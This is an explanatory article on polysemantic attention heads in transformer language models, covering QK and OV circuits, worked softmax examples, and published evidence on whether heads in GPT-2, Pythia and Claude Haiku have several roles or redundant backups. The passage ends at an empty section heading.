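# Attention heads with several roles, and whether redundancy between heads protects those roles

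## What an attention head computes and what the redundancy claim says

An attention head is a unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Much of the computation happens separately at each token's position, and attention heads carry information from one position to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They gave each attention layer eight heads and wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 144 heads.

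That early remark suggests that each head has one job, but later work indicates that a single head can do unrelated jobs in different contexts, and that several heads can work on the same job. If a head does the wrong one of its jobs, other heads that share the right job might therefore make up for it. Whether they do is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some formal setup.

### One head, step by step

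A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. It starts as a list of numbers learned for that token, and every layer adds its output to it. The vector had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which are feed-forward networks that process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

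Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These vectors are short, with 64 entries each in the original model. The head then scores each position $j$ from which position $i$ might read, by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$:

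$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. The division is meant to help training. If the entries of two vectors are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so scores tend to be larger when $d$ is larger. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the gradient through the next step very small. In models that generate text, a mask also sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so a head can read only from the current token and earlier ones.

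A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and a head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The weights sum to one, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observed that heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matches. The value vectors at those tokens are small, so the head adds very little.

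Finally the head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds it to the residual stream along with the output of every other head in the layer:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i$$

The original paper describes this last step differently, as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Their description makes it clear that heads in one layer run independently and that later components receive only the total. Suppose a later layer depends on a vector of a certain size in a certain direction. One head can supply all of it, three heads can supply a third each, or two heads can supply too much while another subtracts the excess. The later layer gets the same input in every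 case.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

The four matrices work in pairs. The query and key matrices combine into $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which sets where the head attends; this is the QK circuit. The value and output matrices combine into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which sets what the head writes once it attends somewhere; this is the OV circuit. With them, the output of a head is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

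Both combined matrices are as wide as the residual stream, but each first maps its input to a short vector, so a head whose value vectors have 64 entries can write in at most 64 independent directions.

In the formula, the reading position $i$ affects only the weights $A_{ij}$. So even if a head has more than one job, once it gives a token a certain weight, it writes the same vector for that token, whatever feature of the context made it attend there.

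### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Two types of head come up often in this research. One is the previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. In "the cat sat", such a head attends from "sat" to "cat" and adds a vector encoding the previous token to the residual stream at "sat".

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", which induction heads tend to continue with "sat on the mat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the earlier "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. It can locate "sat" only because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already recorded at that position that the preceding token was "cat". This information becomes part of the key at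 "sat", and the query at the second "cat" matches it.

The rule does not depend on which words are involved, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. In larger models, the match can be inexact. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from the word "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches on the vowel sound, and its OV circuit copies the line break as a literal induction head would.

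### Roles, shared roles and redundancy

A role consists of a kind of context, the token a head attends to in that context, and what the head writes as a result. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. Counting roles takes some judgement. A head that continues both repeated names and repeated phrases has one role, because one rule covers both.

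A polysemantic head has two or more unrelated roles, and a monosemantic head has one. Luger and colleagues describe a clear case of a polysemantic head, again in Claude Haiku 3.5, with three roles that no single rule about language connects. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" back to "interpret". It also attends from one line break to an earlier one, as part of computing the current line's width.

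A role is shared when several heads contribute to it. It is redundant only if some of those heads could fail and the rest would still perform the role well enough. In the minimal two-head version of the "The cat sat" example, the heads share a role without being redundant, because they do different parts of the work and losing either one breaks the continuation.

Heads that look like copies of each other may not work as backups. A head can carry only so much information from one token to another, and Elhage and colleagues note that a model sometimes uses an additional head with the same attention pattern to move more. The second head then carries different information from the first. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) examines why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads, and finds that some work mainly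 when a long stretch of text repeats, while others generally respond to short repeats. Heads like these might compensate for one another on some texts but not on others.

Whether a role has redundancy also depends on how much each head contributes, not just on how many heads share it. If the rest of a model favours a wrong token by 3 logits, and three heads each add 2 to the right token's logit, the right token wins by 3. It still wins by 1 if one head fails, so the role has redundancy. If each head added only 1.2, the right token would win by 0.6 with all three heads working but lose by 0.6 if one failed, so the role would have no redundancy even though three heads share it.

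### Misfires and deletions

A misfire is a head acting on one of its roles where the context required another. The output the model needed is then too weak, a wrong output is present, or both. Elhage and colleagues found a simple, related error in one-layer transformers. One head raised the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". Since the head writes the same thing whenever it attends to "keep", it also had to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They saw such errors often, but thought the model probably still benefited on balance.

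Researchers mostly study failure through ablation, which means replacing a head's output or attention pattern with something uninformative, such as zero, an average over many texts, or a pattern that attends to the first token. If the predictions get worse, something in the model depended on that head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how interventions on heads became a key method for establishing cause and effect in transformers, after a period when researchers mainly visualised attention. Ablation is also easy to apply in bulk. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 models.

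An ablation usually removes a head's contribution, though, without putting anything misleading in its place. In the earlier example, three heads each add 2 points to the right token, and the wrong token has a lead of 3. Deleting one head leaves the right token ahead, 4 to 3. If that head instead misfires and adds its 2 points to the wrong token, the wrong token wins 5 to 4, even though the amount of redundancy is the same.

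A second mismatch is that deleting a polysemantic head removes all its roles from that computation, whereas a misfiring head stays active but in the wrong way. Deletion can also trigger self-repair, in which later components change their output and restore part of what the ablation removed, but a misfire may not trigger the same response. Tolerating the loss of a head is therefore a related but probably easier test for a model than tolerating a misfire.

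### The hypothesis as three claims

The idea that redundancy protects a model from its own polysemantic heads joins three claims:

1. The many-roles claim: heads in trained models commonly have several unrelated roles.
2. The coverage claim: each role has several heads behind it, with enough to spare that the others can deliver if one fails.
3. The protection claim: this coverage is the reason why a misfire by one head does little harm.

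The many-roles claim can hold without the coverage claim. Luger and colleagues argue this theoretically by comparing heads with neurons in an MLP layer. A neuron writes in a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one it responded to. A head can write in many directions, so it can use a different direction for each role, and later layers can tell the roles apart without using other heads. The reverse is also possible, since a model could have several copies of every head and give each copy a single role.

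A single head that seems uninterpretable also isn't enough to show which arrangement is present. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, says that such a head may be polysemantic, may be one part of a computation spread over several heads, or may appear uninterpretable because the analyst divided the model in the wrong place. In attention superposition, an extreme case of spreading, a role is visible only in a combination of heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report attention computations that span several heads in a small language model with 67 million parameters. This is evidence that heads share computations, but coverage in the sense above also requires a surplus.

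Even if both of these claims are true, the protection claim could be false. Misfires might do little harm for reasons unrelated to spare heads. They might be rare or too weak to change a prediction, or later layers might not use their output. The spare heads might also fail to help if the context that makes one head misfire makes the others misfire in the same way. To support the protection claim, an experiment would have to make a head misfire and show that the damage is greater when the heads that share the required role are removed than when they are left in place. No published experiment appears to have done this directly, so the protection claim is a conjecture for now.

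## How one head can hold several roles, and how they collide

A head applies the same query, key, value and output matrices to every text. If it has two unrelated roles, those matrices must contain two rules for where to attend and two for what to write. This is possible because $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are each a sum of many simple terms, and different roles can use different terms. But the head has only one attention pattern at each position, so even roles that use different terms can compete for attention when both apply to the same text.

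### Two roles in one set of weights

In terms of the combined query-key matrix, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This is a bilinear form: the score is proportional to either vector if the other stays fixed. The matrix is wide, but its rank is at most $d$, the length of the query. A matrix of rank $d$ is a sum of $d$ terms, each of which pairs one direction on the query side with one direction on the key side. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to find such terms:

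$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r=1}^{d} \lambda_r\, a_r b_r^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{r=1}^{d} \lambda_r\, (a_r \cdot x_i)(b_r \cdot x_j)$$

The directions $a_r$ and $b_r$ are the singular vectors of the matrix. The $a_r$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the $b_r$. The singular value $\lambda_r$ sets the strength of each term. Each term multiplies the current position's component along one of its two directions by the candidate position's component along the other, so it contributes nothing unless both components are nonzero.

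Take an imaginary head with two roles. In role A, it attends from a pronoun to the name of the person and copies the name's identity. In role B, it attends from any token inside brackets to the opening bracket and records that the bracket is still open. Suppose the residual stream represents "pronoun", "name", "inside brackets" and "opening bracket" by four perpendicular directions of length 1, written $p$, $n$, $u$ and $b$. Researchers call such directions features. Two terms are then enough for both attention rules:

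$$\frac{W_{QK}}{\sqrt{d}} = 4\, p\, n^\top + 5\, u\, b^\top$$

A pronoun gives a name an attention score of 4, and a word inside brackets gives the opening bracket a score of 5. The two rules don't interfere, because an ordinary word inside brackets gives names a score of 0 and a pronoun outside brackets gives earlier brackets a score of 0. The attention score in a GPT-2 Small head can include up to 64 terms of this kind.

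The OV matrix splits in the same way:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{r=1}^{d} \omega_r\, o_r v_r^\top, \qquad W_{OV}\, x_j = \sum_{r=1}^{d} \omega_r\, (v_r \cdot x_j)\, o_r$$

Each term reads the attended token along $v_r$ and writes along $o_r$. Role B needs only one term, which reads "opening bracket" and writes "bracket still open". Role A needs more, because telling many names apart takes several numbers. If A uses ten terms and their output directions are all perpendicular to B's, a later layer can read either role's output without picking up the other's.

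The separation has a limit, because what a head writes for a token doesn't depend on why it attended there. Its outputs for a name and a bracket differ only because the two tokens contain different features. If two roles made the head attend to the same token for different reasons, it would write the same thing for both.

A head with room for 64 terms may have room for fewer than 64 roles. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that copies content which earlier computation has marked as relevant, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question or the right label in a sentiment task. Different features activate the head in each case, but its key matrix maps many of them close together. Their tentative best guess is that the head has a single role that takes up many terms. They suspect that some roles need only two to six terms, while others may need nearly all of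 a head's terms.

### Polysemanticity with and without superposition

Unlike an attention head, an MLP neuron writes along only one direction. If its activation is 2 on a pronoun and also 2 on a token inside brackets, it adds the same vector both times, so later layers need other neurons to tell the two cases apart.

That arrangement is superposition, in which a network encodes features in overlapping combinations of units, usually because it has more features than units. If later layers can tell a polysemantic neuron's meanings apart, the neuron must therefore be part of a superposition. A polysemantic head doesn't have to be part of one, because it can write each role along its own directions, as the imaginary head does. This is what Luger and colleagues mean when they say that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

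A head can also be polysemantic with superposition. If ten roles each needed ten output directions, they would need 100 in a head that has 64, so some outputs would have to overlap, and later layers would need other heads to separate them. A role might also be spread across several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues divided a small model's query and key matrices into pieces and found that none sat entirely in one head, which they treat as weak evidence of computations that span heads. Luger and colleagues have not determined which arrangement applies to the Haiku head that handles years, split words and line breaks.

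### What training finds in a toy head

The algebra shows that a head can give each role its own terms, but training might not produce that separation. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* using a toy model, a very small network trained on artificial data whose features were directly observable. The network compresses a list of features into a shorter vector, then reconstructs the list. Franco and colleagues added an attention head and trained it to attend whenever chosen pairs of features appeared, one in the query token and the other in the key token.

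When one pair was chosen among 20 features, the trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose singular vectors on the query and key sides lined up with the pair's two features. This happens because the pair has to produce a high score while every other combination produces a low one, so training moves the matrix toward a single term that responds only to that pair. Franco and colleagues also prove that the match is exact if features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they spread less evenly but don't overlap too much.

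They then trained a head on 20 pairs at once, in a model that stored 100 features in 50 dimensions. The target strengths ranged from 26 for the most important pair to 7 for the least. Each pair got its own singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target strengths. The 40 features in those pairs became perpendicular to the rest, and the other 60 shared the remaining space. The head therefore learned 20 separate attention rules, much like the two in the imaginary head.

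This supports only the QK half of the argument, because the toy head has no value or output matrices. The training objective also penalises overlap between features, which encourages separation. The evidence from real models is less direct. If singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for most of an attention score. Franco and colleagues report that pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

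### Inside the name mover heads

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied SVD to the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small. Their main test was a name-completion task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had labelled several heads "name movers" because they attend to a name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

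GPT-2 adds constants, called biases, when it computes queries, keys and values. Ahmad and colleagues first folded these into the combined matrices, which left 64 terms for each QK matrix and 65 for each OV matrix. They then gave every term a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its strength. Training adjusted only the masks, to keep the predictions close to the full model's while pushing as many masks as possible toward zero. Where a mask reduced an OV term, the method replaced the missing part with the value from an altered prompt that has a different answer.

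The method kept about 9% of the terms for name completion. With only those terms, the model chose the right name 70% of the time, compared with 79% for the full model, and its predictions matched the full model's on 77% of prompts. The method did worse on a task in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given one. It kept about 5% of the terms, and only a third of the predictions matched.

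Ahmad and colleagues then examined individual QK terms in the name mover called head 9.6, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. They numbered the terms from strongest to weakest:

- Term 1 gives a very high score to the first token of the text and little or nothing to the rest.
- Term 7 separates people from actions. It adds 3.5 on average to the scores of names and takes 4.4 from those of verbs such as "went" and "gave".
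- Term 28 picks out names, and tends to favour their first mention. "Kevin" gets 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

Other heads in the same task showed similar divisions. In head 9.9, one term lowers the score of a repeated name by 2.3 relative to its first mention, which steers attention away from John, who is already giving the drink. In head 10.0, one term gives higher scores to names and places, and another lowers the scores of words like "the" and "and". A third term in that head scores the correct name higher than the other name in only 54–59% of cases, not much better than chance.

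Preferring names, avoiding verbs and avoiding repeated names all help with one job, finding the name to copy, whereas the imaginary head's roles are unrelated. The study is therefore good evidence that the terms inside a head can do different things, but weak evidence that a name mover is polysemantic.

Ahmad and colleagues' evidence about output directions comes from a pronoun task, where the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In head 9.7, one OV term promotes masculine pronouns and another promotes plural ones. To test whether these terms affect predictions, Ahmad and colleagues took the gender-related terms from several heads and replaced their activations with the average from prompts about the opposite gender. At normal strength, this changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". At double strength, the figures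 were 100% and 67%. The terms clearly influence the choice of pronoun, but they had to be amplified to reverse most predictions in both directions.

A single term's apparent function can also be misleading. The strongest OV term in head 11.7 promotes feminine pronouns, but it is about equally active in prompts about men and women, so it can't help the model choose between masculine and feminine pronouns. Training drove its mask nearly to zero. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that singular directions correspond to real subroutines, and that they tested only one small model.

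*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of one head with unrelated contents. In Meta's Llama 3.2-1B, one pair of singular vectors in head 25 of layer 11 links holiday-related words to words for seasonal events, which makes the head attend from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". Other singular vectors in the same head concern places. When Cho and colleagues set the holiday pair's strength to zero, the head's attention from "pumpkin" weakened as they had predicted. They warn that a singular vector may mix several features and that a feature may need several vectors. An automated method labeled the vectors, and it can also produce plausible labels for random directions, so the intervention is stronger evidence than the labels.

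### The resting state

Most of the time, a head with a narrow role has nothing useful to attend to. It can then enter a resting state, in which it attends to a default token with a small value vector, commonly the first token in the text.

One more QK term is enough to create it in the imaginary head. The term pairs a feature present at every position with a feature that only the first token has, and adds 2 to the first token's score. The first term that Ahmad and colleagues found in head 9.6 has this form. They also report first-token terms in several other heads and across tasks.

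The resting score also works as a threshold for the roles. A higher resting score suppresses weak, accidental matches, but every role then needs a stronger QK term to work. Suppose the first token scores 2, one other token weakly matches a role and also scores 2, and eleven other tokens score 0. The weak match gets an attention weight of 0.29. If the first token scored 6 instead, the weak match would get only 0.02, but a proper match with a score of 4 would get only 0.12.

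### Competition for attention

The two roles of the imaginary head do not interfere in the QK matrix, but softmax puts their scores in one denominator. Consider the following text, in which each word or punctuation mark is one token:

"After the very long meeting on Monday Mary left early, because she"

At "she", the pronoun term gives "Mary" a score of 4. "After", the first token, scores 2, and the eleven other tokens score 0. The weight on "Mary" is

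$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2 + 11} = \frac{54.6}{73.0} \approx 0.75$$

Now replace the comma with an opening bracket: "left early (because she". The current position is both a pronoun and inside brackets, so both QK terms are active. The bracket's score rises from 0 to 5, and the weights become

$$\text{Mary: } \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^5 + e^2 + 10} \approx 0.25, \qquad \text{bracket: } \frac{e^5}{e^4 + e^5 + e^2 + 10} \approx 0.67$$

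The score of "Mary" is still 4, but two thirds of the weight on it has gone. Role B also loses something, since without "Mary" in the text the bracket would have received 0.89. The outcome depends heavily on how strong the second match is:

| Bracket's score | Weight on "Mary" | Weight on the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.85 |

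The ratio between the two weights is $e$ raised to the difference between the scores, so when the scores differ by one, the higher-scoring role gets 2.7 times the attention of the other. If a single token matched both roles, their scores would add, and the head would attend to it more strongly than either role required.

Ahmad and colleagues met the same constraint in their masking method. They could keep the suppressed terms of the OV matrices in the computation and feed them different inputs, but they left out the suppressed terms of the QK matrices because a single softmax would have mixed two incompatible sets of scores.

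Competition can also be useful. Luger and colleagues note that a head can implement the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A's tokens higher than B's. They do not know how often trained heads do this, because they have so far analysed one pair of tokens at a time, which doesn't reveal competition among several candidates. Training might therefore have favoured scoring the bracket above "Mary" in the imaginary head, and the higher score would be a misfire only if the model needed the name more.

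### Three kinds of misfire

Heads with several roles can misfire in three ways, and separate output directions help with them to very different degrees.

In **capture**, the needed role finds its token, but another role takes most of the attention, as in the bracket example. If full attention to "Mary" would add 4 points to the logit of "Mary" at some later step, the head's contribution drops from 3 points to 1. Separate output directions stop later layers from mistaking the bracket information for a name, but they don't restore the 2 missing points. Whether this loss changes the prediction depends on what else supplies the name, which could include other heads.

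A **false trigger** occurs when a role activates in a context where it doesn't belong. In "we lost :( but she", the bracket is part of a sad face and will never close. If earlier layers mark the following words as "inside brackets" anyway, the head attends to the bracket and writes "bracket still open". Separate output directions don't help, because the wrong output is in the same direction that later layers read for a correct one. The resting state may block a false trigger if the match is weak, and later layers may ignore the output if other evidence contradicts it.

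False triggers are hard to identify from the words alone. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seemed to attend by mistake from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "a real laugh". But the text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related features at the position of "a". The later head tends to link a place to something that doesn't belong with it, and here it linked Ivory Coast to Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as that explanation predicts.

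**Leakage** occurs when the right role is active and the head attends to the right token, but part of its output falls along a direction that belongs to another role. Suppose role A writes a vector of length 10, and the cosine between it and role B's output direction is 0.1. A later layer that reads B's direction then picks up a signal of 1, although B was never active. This error shrinks as the two directions overlap less, and it is zero when they are perpendicular.

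Leakage can also start at the attended token, in which case separate directions don't prevent it. If a token contains features that matter to both roles, the OV circuit writes both outputs whenever the head attends there. One-layer transformers make the "keep … in bay" error because attention to "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay", even though the two have different output directions.

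## Evidence that heads in trained models have several roles

A head's matrices can implement several unrelated roles, but trained models may not use this capacity. Evidence that a head has a second role must rule out two other explanations. Two attention patterns that look different may follow from one rule, or one of the patterns may have no effect on the model's predictions. Researchers have found good candidates for heads with several roles in models ranging from a four-layer research transformer to Claude Haiku 3.5, but the evidence rules out both explanations for few of them.

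### Three attention rules in one head

In 2023, researchers studied how a small transformer completes the documentation of Python functions. The model had four attention layers and no MLP layers, and was trained on web text and code. They noticed that, within the same prompt, head 1.4 acted as an induction head at some positions and as an imprecise previous-token head at others.

To find out what else the head did, they sampled 5,000 prompts from the training data and collected about 5 million rows of attention weights, each containing the weights that the head gives from one position. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour explained at least 95% of the pattern, and otherwise left it unclassified. The most common behaviour was attending to a few tokens just before the current one, followed by the resting state, in which the head attends to the markers at the start and end of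 a text. Unclassified rows were the third largest group.

Many unclassified rows still followed a pattern. In Python, indentation marks blocks of code, and the tokenizer often joins a line break and the spaces after it into one token. When the current token was a line break with three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows were unclassified. The researchers believe that in most of these rows the head attended to another line break with a larger indentation. They also saw a few cases where the head attended from the word "width" to recent arithmetic symbols.

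They then tested whether three of the behaviours mattered. For each, they wrote code-like prompts in which the next token was obvious, and forced the head to attend only to the first token when reading from one chosen position. These are the results at the position where the head showed the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Mean probability of right token |
|---|---|---|---|
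| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same intervention at any other position had little effect. In the induction prompts, for example, it lowered the correct token's probability by less than 5 percentage points. Unlike deleting a whole head, this intervention removes one role at one position and leaves what the head does elsewhere intact.

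The previous-token result differs from the other two. Without the head's contribution, the right token lost more than half its probability but still ranked first in 80% of prompts. Other heads might have been doing the same job, or the right token might have had no strong competitor. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers chose prompts in which the head clearly showed each behaviour, so the large drops don't measure how much each role matters in ordinary text. They also studied where the head attends but not what it writes, and they made little progress in explaining how its weights produce the different patterns. The head might copy whatever it attends to in all three cases. Even then, it would follow three different attention rules, because finding an earlier copy of a token, reading the neighbouring token and finding a bigger indentation require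 different information. The researchers believe models use one head for many purposes because this saves parameters, but they didn't test that explanation.

### Succession and acronyms

A second case comes from a larger model and from ordinary text. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that move one step along an ordered sequence, for instance by promoting "Tuesday" after attending to "Monday". To find these heads, they ran each token's initial vector through the model's first MLP layer and one head's OV matrix, then converted the result into logits. A head passed on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day. They tested eight types of sequence, including numbers, months and letters, and called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

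This test can't reveal any role other than succession. Gould and colleagues therefore took the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, and tested it on 128 random passages of 512 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of text. At every position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the final logits with its average contribution and checked whether the model's prediction of the next token got worse. They also identified "winning cases", the positions where ablating this head lowered the correct token's logit more than ablating any other head did.

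They sorted the positions where the head helped into four categories. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement. The other three were acronyms, copying, and a "greater-than" behaviour in which the head promotes a later member of a sequence other than the next one, such as "third" after "first". Another 28.7% fitted none of the four.

The acronym category is the best evidence of a second role, because a rule about the order of days or numbers can't explain how the head helps predict acronyms. For example, the head helps the model predict "AP" after "where one or more access points (". A prediction counted as an acronym only if its last letter matched the first letter of the token the head attended to most. The head might attend to "Defense" when the correct next token is "OSD".

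The other two categories are less convincing as separate roles. The head's OV matrix generally favours later members of a sequence over earlier ones, so the greater-than behaviour may be a less exact form of succession. Copying was loosely defined as cases where the correct token appeared earlier in the text, at one of the five most-attended positions, and it was negligible among the winning cases. The head therefore has two well-supported roles, and possibly more.

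Gould and colleagues note that these roles can occur in the same context. A text containing "the First Limited Corporation" might continue with "Second" or "FLC". A head that attended to "First" might promote both continuations, as in the "keep … in bay" error.

### The line-width head

A few roles seem to cover most of the activity of the Haiku head that joins split years, joins split words and links line breaks. Researchers had previously studied this head only for its part in computing a line's width. Luger and colleagues noticed the other behaviours by looking at which tokens attended to which. Because different tokens can produce almost the same query or key inside a head, they also needed to check that the head represented the three cases differently.

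Luger and colleagues collected the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and recorded the head's queries, keys and outputs for those pairs. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets of vectors, the pairs formed separate clusters for years, split words and line breaks. They had labelled the pairs using simple rules about the tokens, such as "1" followed by a three-digit number, so the labels didn't depend on the PCA.

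PCA can show separate clusters whose differences have no effect on attention scores, and it can show a single cloud when the points differ in directions with less variance. Luger and colleagues use it to generate hypotheses, not to test them. They are still fairly confident that this head is polysemantic, because the clusters match the token patterns and most of the examples they looked at fit one of the three behaviours. The survey of head 1.4 left a large share of that head's activity unclassified. However, Luger and colleagues don't report removing their head's roles one at a time, so the evidence that each role affects predictions is stronger for head 1.4.

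The years role also had an unexpected limit. When Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits all of these years in the same way. The attention patterns and features in individual examples had suggested that the head handled the whole range. Knowing a head's roles is therefore not enough to predict when each will activate, which makes misfires hard to anticipate.

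### How common such heads are

Researchers usually choose heads like these because their behaviour is striking. Luger and colleagues say they picked the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly, although they found it without much searching and expect to find more. Estimating how common polysemantic heads are requires examining every head in a model, including the unremarkable ones.

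Kissane and colleagues did this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces a vector of 64 numbers before its output matrix is applied. For each layer, Kissane and colleagues joined the 12 vectors into one vector of 768 numbers and trained an SAE on it. Each feature is therefore a direction with 768 entries. The first 64 belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on.

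The length of each 64-number slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. If $d_{f,k}$ is the slice of feature $f$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share is

$$h_{f,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{f,k} \rVert}{\sum_{m=1}^{12} \lVert d_{f,m} \rVert}$$

If one head's slice has length 0.8, two others have length 0.1 each, and the rest have length zero, the first head's share is 0.8. For every head in the model, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features in which that head had the largest share. Co-author Robert Krzyzanowski then examined the texts that activated these features and the tokens the features promoted.

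In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features seemed closely related. The other 130 make up 90% of the heads, and this is the source of the estimate that at least 90% are polysemantic. An earlier write-up of the survey divided the heads more finely:

| The head's ten leading features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Clearly in two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
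| None of these | 118 | 81.9% |

The write-up's summary describes 9% of heads as "plausibly monosemantic" and 5% as "mostly monosemantic". These figures are consistent with the 90% estimate, which counts the eight "mostly monosemantic" heads as polysemantic. Counting them as monosemantic would lower the polysemantic share to 85%.

Looking at only ten features makes it easy to miss a role. If a head's first ten features all concern prepositions but its eleventh concerns web addresses, the head would be classed as monosemantic. The researchers therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence that a head has one role, and ten unrelated features as much stronger evidence that it has several. If this were the only source of error, "at least 90%" would be a safe statement of the result.

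Other errors could make the estimate too high. All ten leading features of head 5.10 respond to the general subject of a text and promote words related to it. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but they admit that it could plausibly be a general "context" head with one role. An SAE can also split one role into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next token. An annotator can easily recognise these as one role, but might not recognise that the features of a more abstract role belong together.

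Another limitation is that the shares measure how much of a feature's direction belongs to a head, not how often the feature is active or how much the model depends on it. A rare feature that comes almost entirely from one head can therefore rank above a common one that several heads produce. The survey also focused on features that come mostly from a single head, so it may have missed roles that a head performs jointly with others.

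Two checks support the method. Krzyzanowski wrote his descriptions mostly without knowing which heads earlier researchers had studied, and they matched known induction heads, previous-token heads and successor heads. The leading features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking ends of web addresses. Kissane and colleagues tested this without an SAE by building prompts for each task and ablating the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 damaged the predictions most on both tasks.

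That experiment is good evidence that head 10.2 has two unrelated roles, but it covers only one of the 130 heads. The results were messier when the researchers looked for other heads' supposed behaviours in ordinary web text, partly because their first descriptions had been too broad. The 90% figure is therefore best read as one annotator's judgement about each head's leading features. It suggests that polysemanticity is common in GPT-2 Small, but the exact percentage depends on how closely related two features must be to count as one role.

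### One role with the wrong description

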